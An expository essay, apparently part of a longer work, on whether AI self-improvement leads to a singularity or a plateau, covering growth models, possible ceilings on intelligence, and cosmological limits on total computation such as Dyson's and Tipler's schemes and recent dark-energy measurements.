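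On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument. A method with a lower exponent could be used to repeatedly shrink a type of network that checks whether all the items in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such method exists. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2 than by the answer. He had not expected that to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP.

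The table shows what each exponent means when *n* is one million. The times are for a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Exponent | *n* to that power | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (school method) | 10¹⁸ | 17 minutes |
| 2.81 (Strassen) | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 70 seconds |
| 2.37 (best before autumn 2026) | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.17 seconds |
| 2.25 (the proved optimum) | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 (the old conjecture) | 10¹² | 0.001 seconds |

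Going from *n*³ to *n*²·²⁵ divides the count by about 32,000. This compares only the powers of *n*. Real methods multiply them by constants that can be huge, so a method with a lower power may not be faster at this size. The floor does apply at this size, as Maier reports that any method needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every *n* from 2 upward. For *n* = one million that is 1.6 × 10¹³, so no intelligence could improve on the school method's 10¹⁸ multiplications by a factor of more than about 63,000.

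A superintelligence could save time in other ways, such as building faster chips, accepting approximate answers or exploiting patterns in the numbers. The theorem doesn't rule out the last two, because it covers only exact methods that work for every pair of matrices. A superintelligence could also design minds that need fewer matrix multiplications, and a limit on that task wouldn't constrain a mind that could do without it.

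On some tasks, existing methods leave almost no room for improvement. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding one, with most of the ideas coming from an OpenAI model. It takes time proportional to the size of the network and, unlike an equally fast earlier method, does not rely on random choices. Any method has to read the whole network, so even an AI that had mastered all of physics could improve on this one only by a constant factor.

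## Whether growth ends in a singularity or a plateau

The proven exponent of 9/4 limits only a single task. If each generation of AI designs a better one, overall ability might still grow forever, level off at a ceiling, or pass every finite level before a fixed date. Writers have used "singularity" for all three.

### From explosion to singularity

Before the process had a name, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) supposed that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with a baby's for many times the cost, and one with a baby Newton's for only a little more. They could then teach this last machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger, more economical one.

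Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones and leave people far behind, which Good called an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. This argument works just as well if the improvements eventually stop, as long as they stop far above human ability.

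The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff added equations that run to infinity. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d*x*/d*t* = 0.173 *cx*

*R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. With the constant set at 0.173, computing power per dollar doubles every four years if the community stays at its original size. Cheaper computing adds researchers, who then make computing cheaper still. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the original community at the starting price, *c* becomes infinite after about 11 years. This takes between four and five years with ten times the spending and about 21 years with a tenth of it, so a hundredfold difference in spending moves the date by only about 17 years.

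Solomonoff's 11 years would have begun around 2025, based on the hardware prices he expected. He did not believe in the infinity, and warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had talked of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge took up the term "singularity" in a 1983 article, according to *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), and made it widely known with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). That paper tied the term to the creation of superhuman intelligence, which Vinge expected between 2005 and 2030. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

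### Three meanings of the word

In mathematics, the relevant kind of singularity is a vertical asymptote, a date that a curve approaches while rising without limit. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recalls a famous example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth had departed from the curve by the 1970s.

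Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. His slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* describe a singularity as "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He compared it with singularities in physics, where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. He thought science fiction writers had already run into this "opaque wall" when they tried to imagine the future. This limit depends on who is forecasting. A superintelligence might easily foresee a future that baffles a novelist in 1993, and growth in that future might either reach a ceiling or continue forever.

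Many writers use "singularity" more loosely for any very fast change. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, uses it to mean that a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence grows exponentially. He notes that this is not a mathematical singularity, since 2*ᵗ* is finite at every time *t*. Chalmers uses the term for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity.

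*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term. One is the middle of an S-shaped curve, where growth starts to slow toward a ceiling. One fit he cites puts that point for physics in 1925. Sandberg found that few people, if any, thought infinite progress in finite time was plausible.

### What it takes to reach infinity

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from August 2026, works out which kinds of growth would produce a vertical asymptote. Let *A* be some measure of an AI's ability. Most recent models assume that its rate of growth is a power of its present level:

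d*A*/d*t* = *kAʳ*

If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is 1/2, *A* grows like *t*². If *r* is even slightly above 1, *A* becomes infinite at a finite time.

The exponent comes from a standard economic model in which *L* researchers improve a technology, whose level is *A*, at a rate proportional to *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β). λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is positive because people find the easy ideas first. If AI does all the research, and *A* is how efficiently it uses a fixed stock of chips, then doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers. *L* is therefore proportional to *A*, and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. *A* then reaches infinity in a finite time if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the exponent is 1.2. With β at 0.8, it is 0.8, and *A* grows like *t*⁵. Ord notes that a model like this describes an explosion in the amount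 of AI labor, since the researchers become more numerous without becoming cleverer.

A power of *A* is only one possible rule. For any rule d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*) under which *A* always increases, a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the time the whole climb takes:

*T* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*)

If the total is finite, *A* has a singularity at *T*. Otherwise, *A* is finite at every date, though it may still grow faster than any exponential.

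The table shows growth under three rules. The first is d*A*/d*t* = *A*², starting from 1, which gives 1/(1 − *t*). The second is d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, with natural logarithms and starting from *e* (about 2.718), which gives *e* raised to the power *eᵗ*. The third is logistic growth with a ceiling of 1,000, d*A*/d*t* = *A*(1 − *A*/1,000), starting from 1.

| Time | *A*² | *A* log *A* | Logistic |
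|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 | no finite value | 15.2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | none | 5.3 × 10⁸ | 19.7 |
| 5 | none | 2.9 × 10⁶⁴ | 129 |
| 10 | none | about 10⁹⁵⁶⁶ | 957 |

Under the first rule, *A* takes 0.9 units of time to go from 1 to 10, then 0.09 to reach 100 and 0.009 to reach 1,000. The times for all such tenfold rises add up to exactly 1, so *A* becomes infinite after 1 unit. Under the second, *A* takes 0.69 units to go from 10 to 100, 0.41 to reach 1,000 and 0.29 to reach 10,000. Each tenfold rise is still quicker than the one before, but the times shrink so slowly that their total grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. *A* therefore remains finite at all times.

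The logistic curve looks exponential at first. At time 3 it is at 19.7, compared with 20.1 for an exponential curve from the same start. It rises fastest at about time 6.9, when it reaches 500, half its ceiling.

A growth rate of *A* log *A* could arise if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this rule in a 2003 discussion because it avoids infinity. But the range of rules between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. If the rate is *A*(log *A*)² instead, a curve that starts at *A* = *e* becomes infinite at time 1.

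Some growth theorists have rejected any equation that produces infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg thinks this goes too far, because an equation can fit well for a while even if it fails later. Equations for gravity also have singularities, and physicists take these as a sign of where the theory stops applying.

Nobody can tell which curve growth is following from a limited period of data. If *r* is 1.001 and both *k* and the starting level are 1, *A* becomes infinite at time 1,000. At time 10, an exponential curve from the same start has passed 22,000, and *A* is only 5 percent higher. Measurements of AI ability are much too rough to detect that difference reliably, and the growth rule might change later anyway.

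### Generation time

These equations assume that every improvement immediately helps with the next. Real improvements come in steps, because a better AI must be trained before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

Suppose that each generation adds *A*² to the ability *A* of the one before. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and passes 10⁵² in the eighth generation. If every generation takes a year, this growth never reaches a singularity, because only finitely many generations occur by any given date and each adds a finite amount. Under the continuous version of the same rule, ability would become infinite by the end of the first year.

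A stepwise process can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the gains add up to more than any finite amount. In Chalmers's example, machines work for two years by their own clock to design successors that are twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. In calendar time, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. With a day and a half to go, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast as the first ones but only 2.6 times as intelligent, so nearly all of the rise in intelligence would come in the last instant.

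Whether growth reaches a singularity depends far more on shortening the steps than on enlarging them, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2ᴬ. If *A* starts at 1, it reaches about 10⁶²⁰ after four generations, or 25 months. But there is never a singularity, because the total time taken by the generations grows without limit. In the second, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. *A* takes about 64 years to gain 100, then passes every finite level before year 101. Growth with a singularity can therefore be much slower, for any purpose people care about, than growth without one.

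Nobody has a plausible way to reduce generation times to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to print chips can take decades. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* likewise gives the software loop the shortest delays and the chip production loop the longest. AI could shorten all these delays, but the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower loops advanced too.

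If generation times reach a floor and each generation multiplies ability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential, which can still be very fast. At 10 percent per generation, it takes about 800 generations to cover the 33 orders of magnitude of improvement that Davidson and colleagues estimated were still possible from the AI of early 2025. That would take a little over two years if the floor is one day, and 66 years if it is one month. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, from which outsiders would learn more than from asking whether growth is "heading for a singularity".

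### When a measure goes to infinity and ability does not

Walsh also objected that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it, since taking logarithms turns an exponential curve into a straight line. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating and exponentially in odds.

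A vertical asymptote remains after this change of scale. If *A* is 1/(1 − *t*), its logarithm also passes every finite level before time 1, though it grows much more slowly. The asymptote disappears only if the new scale maps an unlimited range to a limited one.

Suppose an AI does a job in one-minute steps and gets 90 percent of them right, so that it makes a mistake every 10 minutes on average. If its reliability rises by one percentage point a year, the average time between mistakes, *A*, reaches 20 minutes after five years, 100 minutes after nine, and infinity after ten. After *t* years, *A* equals 100/(10 − *t*), a hyperbola with a singularity at ten years, and it obeys the rule d*A*/d*t* = *A*²/100. Over the same decade, reliability rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 percent, and at the end the AI has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of job.

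Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where the first equations gave an infinity that later proved to be an artifact of the coordinates. He thinks the same caution applies to the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, a widely used measure of the longest tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but the AI might still be bad at learning from a few examples, and a rival might solve harder problems with far less computing.

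Effective compute could mislead in the same way. With unlimited computing, an AI could practice endlessly at tasks where a program can check the answer, such as proving theorems, but more practice might not help with tasks where nothing can grade the answers reliably. In that case, some abilities would remain below human level even after a singularity in effective compute.

### What might stop the growth

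Walsh and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued about the limits of machine intelligence a decade ago. Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would grow explosively. Physics sets some limits, and others might emerge from complexity, as seems to happen with the 100 to 250 stable relationships a human brain can manage. He saw little reason to assume that a limit on intelligence would be far above the human level. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that limits certainly exist but might be so distant that growth would still look like an explosion to people.

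Yampolskiy has the stronger argument about computing hardware, because present chips are far from the Landauer limit. The question is still open for intelligence itself, because nobody can measure how close humans are to the maximum.

They also disagreed about diminishing returns. Walsh imagined an AI whose every generation improves by half as much as the last, so it could improve itself forever without doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy answered with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, whose sum grows without limit even though its terms shrink, so diminishing returns alone don't determine whether intelligence levels off. But that sum takes thousands of generations to pass 10, which is far too slow to be an explosion.

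Walsh's best argument was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving the way one learns. His evidence was that people had made all the advances in deep learning algorithms. That evidence is out of date, because by 2026 AI was writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. The distinction still matters, because a system could become very good at today's research methods but fail to invent better ones.

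Ord lists six places where growth might level off. The last column of the table gives what it would take to go higher.

| Ceiling | Why growth stops there | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unfair game and cannot predict some chaotic systems | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | Algorithms and hardware are already the best possible | More matter and energy |
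| Hardware paradigm | The best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | A different kind of computer |
| Algorithmic paradigm | The best neural network may waste most of its computing | A different kind of algorithm |
| Training data | The data lack context and skills that people cannot put into words | New sources of data |
| Earlier stall | The first AI in the series has some built-in weakness | A different starting point |

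He expects growth to pass through several phases before it reaches whichever ceiling comes first. While humans do all the research, ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times approach their minimum, growth is exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, it slows to a plateau.

This sequence assumes that each generation multiplies ability by a constant factor until the ceiling is near, which nobody has established. If it does, growth would look like the start of a hyperbola only in the second phase, when people could see growth rates rise from year to year and rightly call it an explosion, although no singularity lay ahead.

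### Why a plateau need not be the endpoint stage

Many different limits can stop growth, so a plateau doesn't show that physical law has been fully exploited. Suppose AI reaches the limit of silicon chips and nobody finds a replacement. By the estimates of Davidson and colleagues, its hardware would still be some 30,000 times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows. This would still count as a plateau in Bostrom's sense.

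Of the six ceilings, only the one on intelligence per unit of resource requires the best possible hardware, so it comes closest to the law condition. An AI at that ceiling would still be far from meeting the matter condition, because the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and gathering matter from the rest would take tens of thousands of years even at nearly the speed of light. The AI's total computing power would level off while it had only the solar system to work with, then grow again much more slowly.

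An AI that had reached the upper limit of intelligence might still not have fully exploited physical law or turned the matter around it into computers. It would draw the best possible conclusions from what it knew, but it could still be waiting for the results of a physics experiment, and it might have no interest in converting planets such as Jupiter.

Plateaus can also be temporary. Sandberg describes work by François Meyer and Jacques Vallée, who argued that progress in fields such as power and typesetting had been faster than exponential, even though each individual technology followed an S-shaped curve. Each time a technology leveled off, someone looking only at that technology would have wrongly concluded that growth in the field was over.

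Two intelligence explosions that began from different AIs might stop at different levels, one limited by its data and the other by its algorithms. "After the singularity" therefore refers to a period, like "after the Industrial Revolution", and AI in that period could have almost any level of ability above the human level.

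## Proposals for thinking without end

An AI could keep thinking after its ability levels off, so a ceiling on intelligence need not limit the total amount of thought. Some physicists have looked for ways to make that total infinite. Frank Tipler proposed fitting infinitely many operations into the last moments of a collapsing universe, and Freeman Dyson proposed spreading infinitely many thoughts over an endless, cooling future. Both schemes depend on how the universe expands, and since 1998 astronomers have had strong evidence that its expansion is speeding up.

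### Teilhard de Chardin's Omega Point

The name "Omega Point" comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French paleontologist and Jesuit priest. He wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* in the 1930s, and it came out in 1955, after his death. He saw evolution as a rise in complexity and consciousness, from matter to life to thought. He thought human minds already formed a thinking layer around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. He expected these minds to converge until they united in a supreme consciousness at the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ.

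*The Beginning and the End* describes the Omega Point as an attractor, a state toward which history heads, at a single point in the future. Teilhard did not specify an energy, temperature or number of operations for it. His version implies a mind but gives no way to tell whether that mind's abilities have a limit, and it does not require turning planets into computers.

### Tipler's collapsing universe

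Tipler gave the name a physical meaning, which he set out at length in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). In his version, the universe stops expanding and collapses toward a Big Crunch, a final moment of infinite density. By then life has spread everywhere. An even collapse would heat everything equally, leaving no temperature difference to run an engine. Tipler therefore supposes that life steers the collapse so that space shrinks faster in some directions than in others. Radiation then becomes hotter from some directions than from others, and this difference provides more and more energy as the end approaches.

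Suppose the available energy doubles whenever the time left halves. A computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, so its speed doubles too. With a billion years left, the computer performs some number of operations, *N*, in the next half billion years. In the quarter billion after that, it runs twice as fast for half as long and performs *N* more. It performs another *N* in each later period, however short. The periods add up to a billion years, but the number of operations grows without limit, so minds that measured time by their own thoughts would never reach an end.

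In *Time Without End* (1979), Dyson had reached the opposite conclusion about a collapsing universe. He assumed that life thinks at a speed proportional to its temperature and uses power in proportion to the square of its temperature. In an even collapse, a form of life that stayed as hot as its surroundings would need infinite energy for a finite amount of thought. If it heated up faster than its surroundings, it could have infinitely many thoughts but would still need infinite energy. Dyson saw no source for that much energy, but Tipler's uneven collapse would provide one.

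Tipler's proposal also requires signals to cross the whole universe repeatedly before the end, since otherwise its regions would lose contact and nobody could coordinate the steering. If they never lose contact, all of history ends at a single point, which Tipler called the Omega Point. He identified it with God and argued that its unlimited computing power would let it resurrect the dead as simulations.

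No established theory describes the last part of this process, when the time left is shorter than the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. A billion years shrinks to that length after about 200 halvings. If a computer cannot take steps shorter than the Planck time, the total is about 200*N* rather than infinite.

The more serious problem is that the universe shows no sign of collapsing. If its expansion keeps accelerating, the Big Crunch will never happen and distant regions will permanently lose contact. Tipler later suggested that life could stop the acceleration by converting ordinary matter into energy, but nobody has shown that this would work.

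### Dyson's slow thought in a cooling universe

Dyson preferred a universe that expands forever. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material, so life could move into whatever bodies suit the cold. His "biological scaling hypothesis" describes a copy of a living creature in which every energy and the temperature of the surroundings are reduced by the same factor. He supposed that the copy would have the same experiences, only more slowly. At half the temperature, it would think at half the speed and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy.

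A simplified version of his scheme shows how a finite store of energy could last forever. Suppose a civilization spends half of its remaining energy in each period of activity:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …

After *n* periods the civilization has used 1 − 1/2ⁿ of the store, so it never runs out, but this alone doesn't allow endless thought. At a fixed temperature, each period would contain half as many thoughts as the one before, and the total number of thoughts would have a ceiling. The civilization must also sleep between periods until the temperature has halved. Each thought then takes half as much energy as in the previous period, so every period contains the same number of thoughts, *N*. After *n* periods the civilization has had *nN* thoughts, which eventually exceeds any finite number. Each sleep is longer than the last. If the universe contained only matter, its age would have to grow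 by a factor of 2.8 for each halving of the background temperature.

In Dyson's calculation, life must hibernate to get rid of its waste heat. As life cools, the heat it produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the maximum heat it can radiate into space falls with the cube. Below a certain temperature, a mind that never slept would produce heat faster than it could radiate it. Sleeping part of the time lets it radiate the excess. In his main example, the temperature of life and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to *t*^(−3/8), where *t* is the age of the universe. The table applies his formulas, with a "moment" of thought lasting about one second for a human at 300 K.

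| Age of the universe (now = 1) | Temperature of life | Share of time awake | Moments of thought from now on | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 K | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 16 | 106 K | 35% | 10¹⁸ | 71% |
| 10⁴ | 9.5 K | 3.2% | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 32% |
| 10⁸ | 0.3 K | 0.1% | 10²⁰ | 10% |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.0003 K | 0.0001% | 10²² | 1% |

In Dyson's proposal, a society could have an unlimited number of moments of thought without ever using up its energy. He calculated that if it were as complex as present humanity, it could last forever on the energy the Sun emits in about eight hours.

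Dyson thought immortality would hardly be worthwhile with a finite memory, because people would eventually have to erase every trace of their origins to make room for new experiences. Digital memory cannot grow forever if the number of atoms is fixed, so he suggested analog memory, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands and the stars move apart, observers can measure the angle to more digits. The capacity of this memory has no limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of time, so new permanent memories would become extremely rare.

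### Krauss and Starkman's objections

The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that thought must end in any expanding universe. Their objection about an accelerating universe is the hardest to escape. Such a universe has a horizon, a distance beyond which nothing can ever reach a given observer. According to quantum theory, this horizon gives off faint radiation. If the acceleration comes from a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density never changes, the temperature of the radiation stays at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K forever.

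In the simplified scheme, the temperature can halve only about 100 times between today's 2.7 K and this floor. After that, sleeping no longer reduces the energy each thought needs. The next periods contain *N*/2 thoughts, then *N*/4, then *N*/8, which add up to only *N* more. The total is therefore roughly 100*N* thoughts instead of infinitely many. The horizon's radiation cannot power the machine, because keeping the machine colder than the radiation takes more energy than it could extract from the radiation.

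Krauss and Starkman's other objections apply even without acceleration. A sleeping civilization needs an alarm clock, which uses some energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. If the chance of failure were one in a million for every sleep, failure would be certain over infinitely many sleeps. The civilization could have a chance of lasting forever only if the risk shrank fast enough from one sleep to the next that the sum of all the risks stayed finite. Krauss and Starkman argue that a clock with a finite number of particles cannot become reliable enough.

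They also argue that Dyson's thinkers would eventually stop thinking. A finite quantum system has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Once the temperature falls far below that gap, the system can no longer absorb or give off energy, so it can hold information but not process it. Reversible computing, which avoids the Landauer limit by never erasing anything, doesn't solve this. A mind with finite memory that never erased anything would run out of room for new observations and could only rearrange the data it already had.

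Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted the energy gap argument for digital life but not for analog life. His example was the Black Cloud, an intelligent cloud of dust grains from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. As the cloud cools it spreads out, and the number of quantum states open to each grain grows with the cloud's size to the power of 3/2, so there is no fixed energy gap to freeze it. This answers the objection only if the cloud can keep expanding. With a cosmological constant, its parts would lose contact if it spread beyond the horizon, and it still could not cool below the temperature floor.

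### A limit on all future computation

Four years later, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated the most energy a civilization could collect. They imagine self-copying machines that spread outward at almost the speed of light, convert the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Because the universe is expanding, a machine that leaves now can get only halfway to the horizon before its radiation can no longer reach home, so the machines can use only an eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion also stretches the returning light, which loses seven eighths of its energy on average. The civilization therefore collects at most about 1/64 of the energy in matter within the horizon, or 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

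Dividing this by the Landauer limit at the horizon's temperature gives the number of bits the civilization could ever process:

3.5 × 10⁶⁷ / (2.6 × 10⁻⁵³) ≈ 1.35 × 10¹²⁰

Leaving the matter in place and computing there does not help. The distant computers would waste no energy on transmission, but they would have limited time before losing contact with home. Krauss and Starkman find that they would process about a sixth as many bits.

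The total happens to be close to Lloyd's estimate of all the operations in the observable universe so far. It would take about 400 doublings to reach, so if computing power doubled every 18 months, as in Moore's law, the growth would have to stop within 600 years.

The bound counts irreversible steps, so a reversible computer could take more steps in total. But the horizon's radiation would disturb its memory, and correcting those errors requires erasing bits. Even an error-free machine would eventually repeat itself, because its memory would be finite.

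### What measurements of dark energy imply

The bound assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, is a cosmological constant. That would fix *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, at exactly −1. Since 2024, cosmologists have found hints in several surveys that *w* has been changing.

The main evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. In 2025, its data, combined with observations of supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang, differed from the predictions of a cosmological constant by 4.2 sigma (*ΛCDM in a courtroom*, 2026). Corrections to the supernova data have since reduced this to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. A 3 sigma deviation would occur by chance about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually want 5 sigma before they announce a discovery.

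Other analyses from 2026 also point toward dark energy that changes over time, but they differ on the strength of the evidence. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, added the full results of the separate Dark Energy Survey and found evidence at 3.0 sigma, or between 2.3 and 3.2 sigma when they left out any one kind of evidence. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, got between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma, depending on the supernovae and the formula for *w*. DESI's data alone are still compatible with constant dark energy, according to *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026). *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) reports that the signal with DESI's first-year data weakens substantially without nearby supernovae.

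Experts disagree about DESI's result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by it and the cosmologist George Efstathiou as even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. Both views are compatible with the universe's expansion accelerating now. A team at Yonsei University in Seoul denied in 2025 that it is accelerating, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects that analysis as a false alarm.

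To see what a changing *w* would mean for the future, one could extend the formula that Abbott and colleagues fitted to the past:

*w* = −0.82 − 0.63 × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the size of the universe relative to today. When distances have doubled, *w* would be −0.19, and dark energy would no longer accelerate the expansion, which requires a *w* below −1/3. When distances have quadrupled, *w* would be 1.07, so the pressure would exceed the energy density, which does not happen with ordinary kinds of energy. The formula is a convenient summary of past data but fails as a long-range forecast.

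The limit on computing depends on that long range. Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, showed that even a slight difference between *w* and −1 matters if it lasts forever. If *w* is constant and above −1, the horizon grows and its temperature falls as 1/*t*, fast enough for Dyson's scheme to work. They add that memory would still be finite as long as the acceleration continued, because new material to build it would be out of reach.

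| Future of dark energy | Lowest temperature available | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, *w* = −1 | Stops at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K | At most about 10¹²⁰ bits processed |
| *w* stays at a value between −1 and −1/3 | Falls toward zero | Possibly infinite, but with finite memory |
| Fades away while expansion continues | Falls toward zero | Possibly infinite if Dyson's clocks and analog memory work |
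| *w* stays below −1 | Rises | A much lower limit than 10¹²⁰ |
| Turns into attraction and the universe collapses | Rises without limit | Finite unless Tipler's steering works |

In the fourth case, Krauss and Starkman note that it is better to compute early. *The problem of what exists* adds that such a universe would end in a "big rip" at a finite time.

The measurements of 2024 to 2026 therefore make the bound less certain without replacing it. They slightly favor dark energy that is weakening, but they cannot show how it will behave over the next trillion years. The bound would still hold, though perhaps with a different value, if *w* eventually settled at −1. Schilling calls a Big Crunch a remote possibility. A Big Crunch would meet only one of Tipler's requirements, since life would also have to fill the universe and control its collapse.

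### Waiting for a colder universe

If computing takes less energy in the cold, an advanced civilization might save its energy for later. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) offers this as a solution to Fermi's paradox. Its aestivation hypothesis, named after the word for sleeping through a hot summer, is that early civilizations spread out, secure enough raw material and then go to sleep until the universe is colder.

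A joule can erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits at the horizon's temperature as at today's background temperature. The wait would last about a trillion years, after which further delay would gain nothing because the temperature would stop falling. If dark energy faded and the temperature kept falling, a civilization that wanted the most computation would have no best time to start, because it could always do more by waiting longer. It would need a plan like Dyson's, which uses some of the energy along the way.

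In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson argue that the civilization would gain nothing by waiting. They say the hypothesis assumes that a computer can dispose of its entropy only by sending heat into the cosmic background. A computer with a supply of blank memory can instead swap a random bit for a blank one, which need not use any energy. The swap uses up one blank bit at any temperature.

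Blank memory is one example of a system that is more orderly than it has to be. Today's universe has many others, such as gas that could spread out further and hot stars surrounded by cold space. In principle, each can absorb one bit of a computer's entropy for every bit of disorder it has room for. A civilization has a fixed supply of order, and careful computing uses it at the same rate now as in a trillion years.

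By this argument, a civilization that can use such systems with almost no waste has no reason to wait. One that could only burn fuel and radiate the heat would still benefit from colder surroundings. But the hypothesis is about very advanced civilizations, which should be the best at avoiding waste, so it becomes a much weaker explanation for why we see no signs of them.

Sleeping civilizations also have to preserve the resources they plan to use later. Stars radiate energy into space, so these civilizations might be expected to put them out. The fact that stars still shine is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, because starlight carries away so little of a star's mass.

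### Kurzweil's sixth epoch

Ray Kurzweil's name for the far future, "the universe wakes up", applies whether or not thinking ever stops. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he divides history into six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, life, brains, and technology. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with its technology. In the sixth, the universe wakes up as intelligence spreads outward from Earth and reorganizes the matter and energy it finds. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he describes this reorganization as turning ordinary matter into computronium.

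The sixth epoch therefore comes close to meeting the endpoint stage's condition that matter be turned into computation. It also assumes a mind, since Kurzweil expects the new computers to be intelligent as well as fast. But an epoch is a period, and this one could be under way for billions of years before machines had converted all the matter within reach.

Kurzweil acknowledges that the speed of light limits how fast this can happen. At that speed, intelligence from Earth would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. He argues that if there is any way around the limit, however subtle, a vastly intelligent civilization will find and exploit it. He mentions wormholes, which would be shortcuts through space, and disputed hints that the speed of light has changed slightly over time.

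The hints that the speed of light has changed offer little support for Kurzweil's argument. Dyson discussed a natural nuclear reactor that ran two billion years ago at Oklo in Gabon. The isotopes it left behind show that the strengths of nuclear and electrical forces have changed by no more than a few parts in 10¹⁸ per year. Even if the speed of light had drifted by a comparable amount, this would not show that anyone could raise it at will. Kurzweil's argument also depends on there being a loophole for intelligence to find. Without one, intelligence will never spread to most of the universe, because accelerating expansion has already put it out of reach.

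### Deutsch on unlimited knowledge

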